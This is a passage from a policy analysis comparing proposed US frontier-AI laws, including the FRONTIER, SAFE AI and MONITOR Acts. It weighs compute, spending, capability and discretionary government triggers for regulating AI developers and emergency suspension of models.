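| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Revenue above $50 million, or $500 million for the heaviest duties | Outside the law | Its frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending together | Basic duties; emergency orders possible | In committee; Trahan has since revised it |
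| Anthropic's draft | A compute line; imminent mass harm for blocking a model | Probably covered | Circulated to members of Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | No approval needed until it releases a model | Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment | Tests before internal use, if the definition covers it | Discussion draft of 2 December |

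Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though she said they were still talking. That left the SAFE AI Act as the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy supporting clear rules and outside checks that leave states such as Utah room for their own safeguards. Bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

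Most parts of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if the new Congress passed it quickly and the president signed it in March 2027, those parts would not apply until September 2028. Only the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, published a year before these bills, would regulate the companies that spend most on frontier AI, and it would treat the laboratory very differently. A law that applied to any company spending more than a set sum on AI research and development would cover the laboratory because of its $3 billion, whatever it sold and however many operations it used for any one model.

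One argument for this is that many dangers come from how a company behaves, not from the properties of a single model. A developer can fail to guard its research secrets, give an unreleased system too much access to its own computers, or ignore warnings from staff. A duty to manage such risks makes most sense if it applies to the whole company all the time. Such a law could also require a report on a model like GPT-5, which a compute threshold can miss.

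The approach also avoids disputes about what counts as training compute, because companies already keep audited accounts. Only a handful of firms spend such large sums, so a few borderline cases would matter less than they do with compute.

The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of this idea. Its spending test applies only to companies that have already passed 10^26 operations, and the framework that a large developer must write covers only its frontier models. A company could spend $20 billion on a family of efficient models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and have no duties under the Act. The sponsors had a reason to keep the compute test. Without it, their definition of AI spending would also cover a carmaker developing self-driving software or a bank building fraud detection. A pure spending law would need a narrower definition, limited to general-purpose models, and lawyers would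 argue about which projects it covered.

The most serious gap is a small company with a dangerous model. A start-up that downloaded a strong model, removed its safeguards and spent $5 million adapting it for cyberattacks would fall below any spending threshold high enough to exempt ordinary start-ups. So would a start-up that distilled a larger company's model. Spending tests are good at identifying the companies that advance the frontier, but they miss some that later reach the same capabilities for less money.

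### Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability test would cover the small company and would measure potential harm more directly than any of the figures above. A law could apply, for instance, to any model that reliably helps a novice make a biological weapon. The Center for Data Innovation proposes a definition of this kind. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection applies to it, because developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Mandatory tests would remove that reason, but lawmakers would then need another trigger to decide which developers must run them.

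The July FRONTIER Act makes capability tests one of a large developer's duties. The developer must choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess each frontier model against them with a third party involved, and use the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. The developer decides what counts as dangerous, subject to federal minimum requirements for its framework.

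The laboratory does not have to write a framework, so nothing comparable happens there. Even if it released its model, its public report would not have to describe any risk assessments, because the requirement covers only those conducted under a framework. The verification organizations, which must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, work only for very large developers. The Secretary could order the laboratory to stop using its model, but nobody would have had to produce the evidence for that order. Officials might learn of the danger from an incident report, from a member of the public using the bill's confidential reporting system, or from their own tests if the laboratory agreed to them.

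The SAFE AI Act handles this problem better because government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it. However, it would need many skilled staff. If it covered every company that trained a model above 10^25 operations, CAISI might have to place staff in dozens of companies, so the law would still need some compute or spending threshold to limit their work.

### The government's choice as the trigger

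Since June 2026 the federal government has operated without any such threshold. That month President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Obernolte and Trahan's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which customers could not use again until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026), which gives this account, describes the result as licensing in practice.

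Export controls are a kind of channel trigger. They apply when goods, software or technology go abroad or reach foreign nationals, mainly to keep sensitive technology from rivals. The concern in June was the models' ability to hack computers, which is dangerous wherever the user lives. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who has proposed a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems, said that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". Such a law would fit even less well for a laboratory that keeps its model to itself, because the laboratory exports nothing unless foreign staff have access to the model.

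Discretion lets officials act on a dangerous model within days, without first finding out how many operations its training took or what its developer earned. It also lets them leave a large but harmless model alone. No legislature foresaw which abilities Mythos would have, and a regulator that first had to amend a numerical threshold would have acted too late.

The drawback of government discretion is that companies cannot tell in advance what will cause the government to intervene. According to Lawfare, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It did so only weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's models offline, so its compliance is hard to call voluntary. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without published criteria, a company that gets worse treatment than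 a rival cannot easily show it, and the public cannot tell when officials have let a dangerous model through. Discretion also depends on whether the officials in office are willing to use it.

Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act would keep some of this speed but add limits. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and what the company must do to end it. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A provisional order could have kept Anthropic's models unavailable for the same 19 days in June, but the Secretary would have had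 to put the reasons and the conditions for their return in writing.

Using a fixed number to trigger routine duties and leaving emergency orders to officials' discretion is better than relying on either method alone. Companies must budget for routine duties and officials cannot negotiate each one, but no number identifies the dangerous model in advance. The July bill weakens this combination by applying its emergency power only to developers above 10^26 operations. That power would not cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and officials would again have to look for an export law or another statute that happened to fit.

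In December the administration was still extending its own system. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to be audited, but only after Congress had settled which developers count as large.
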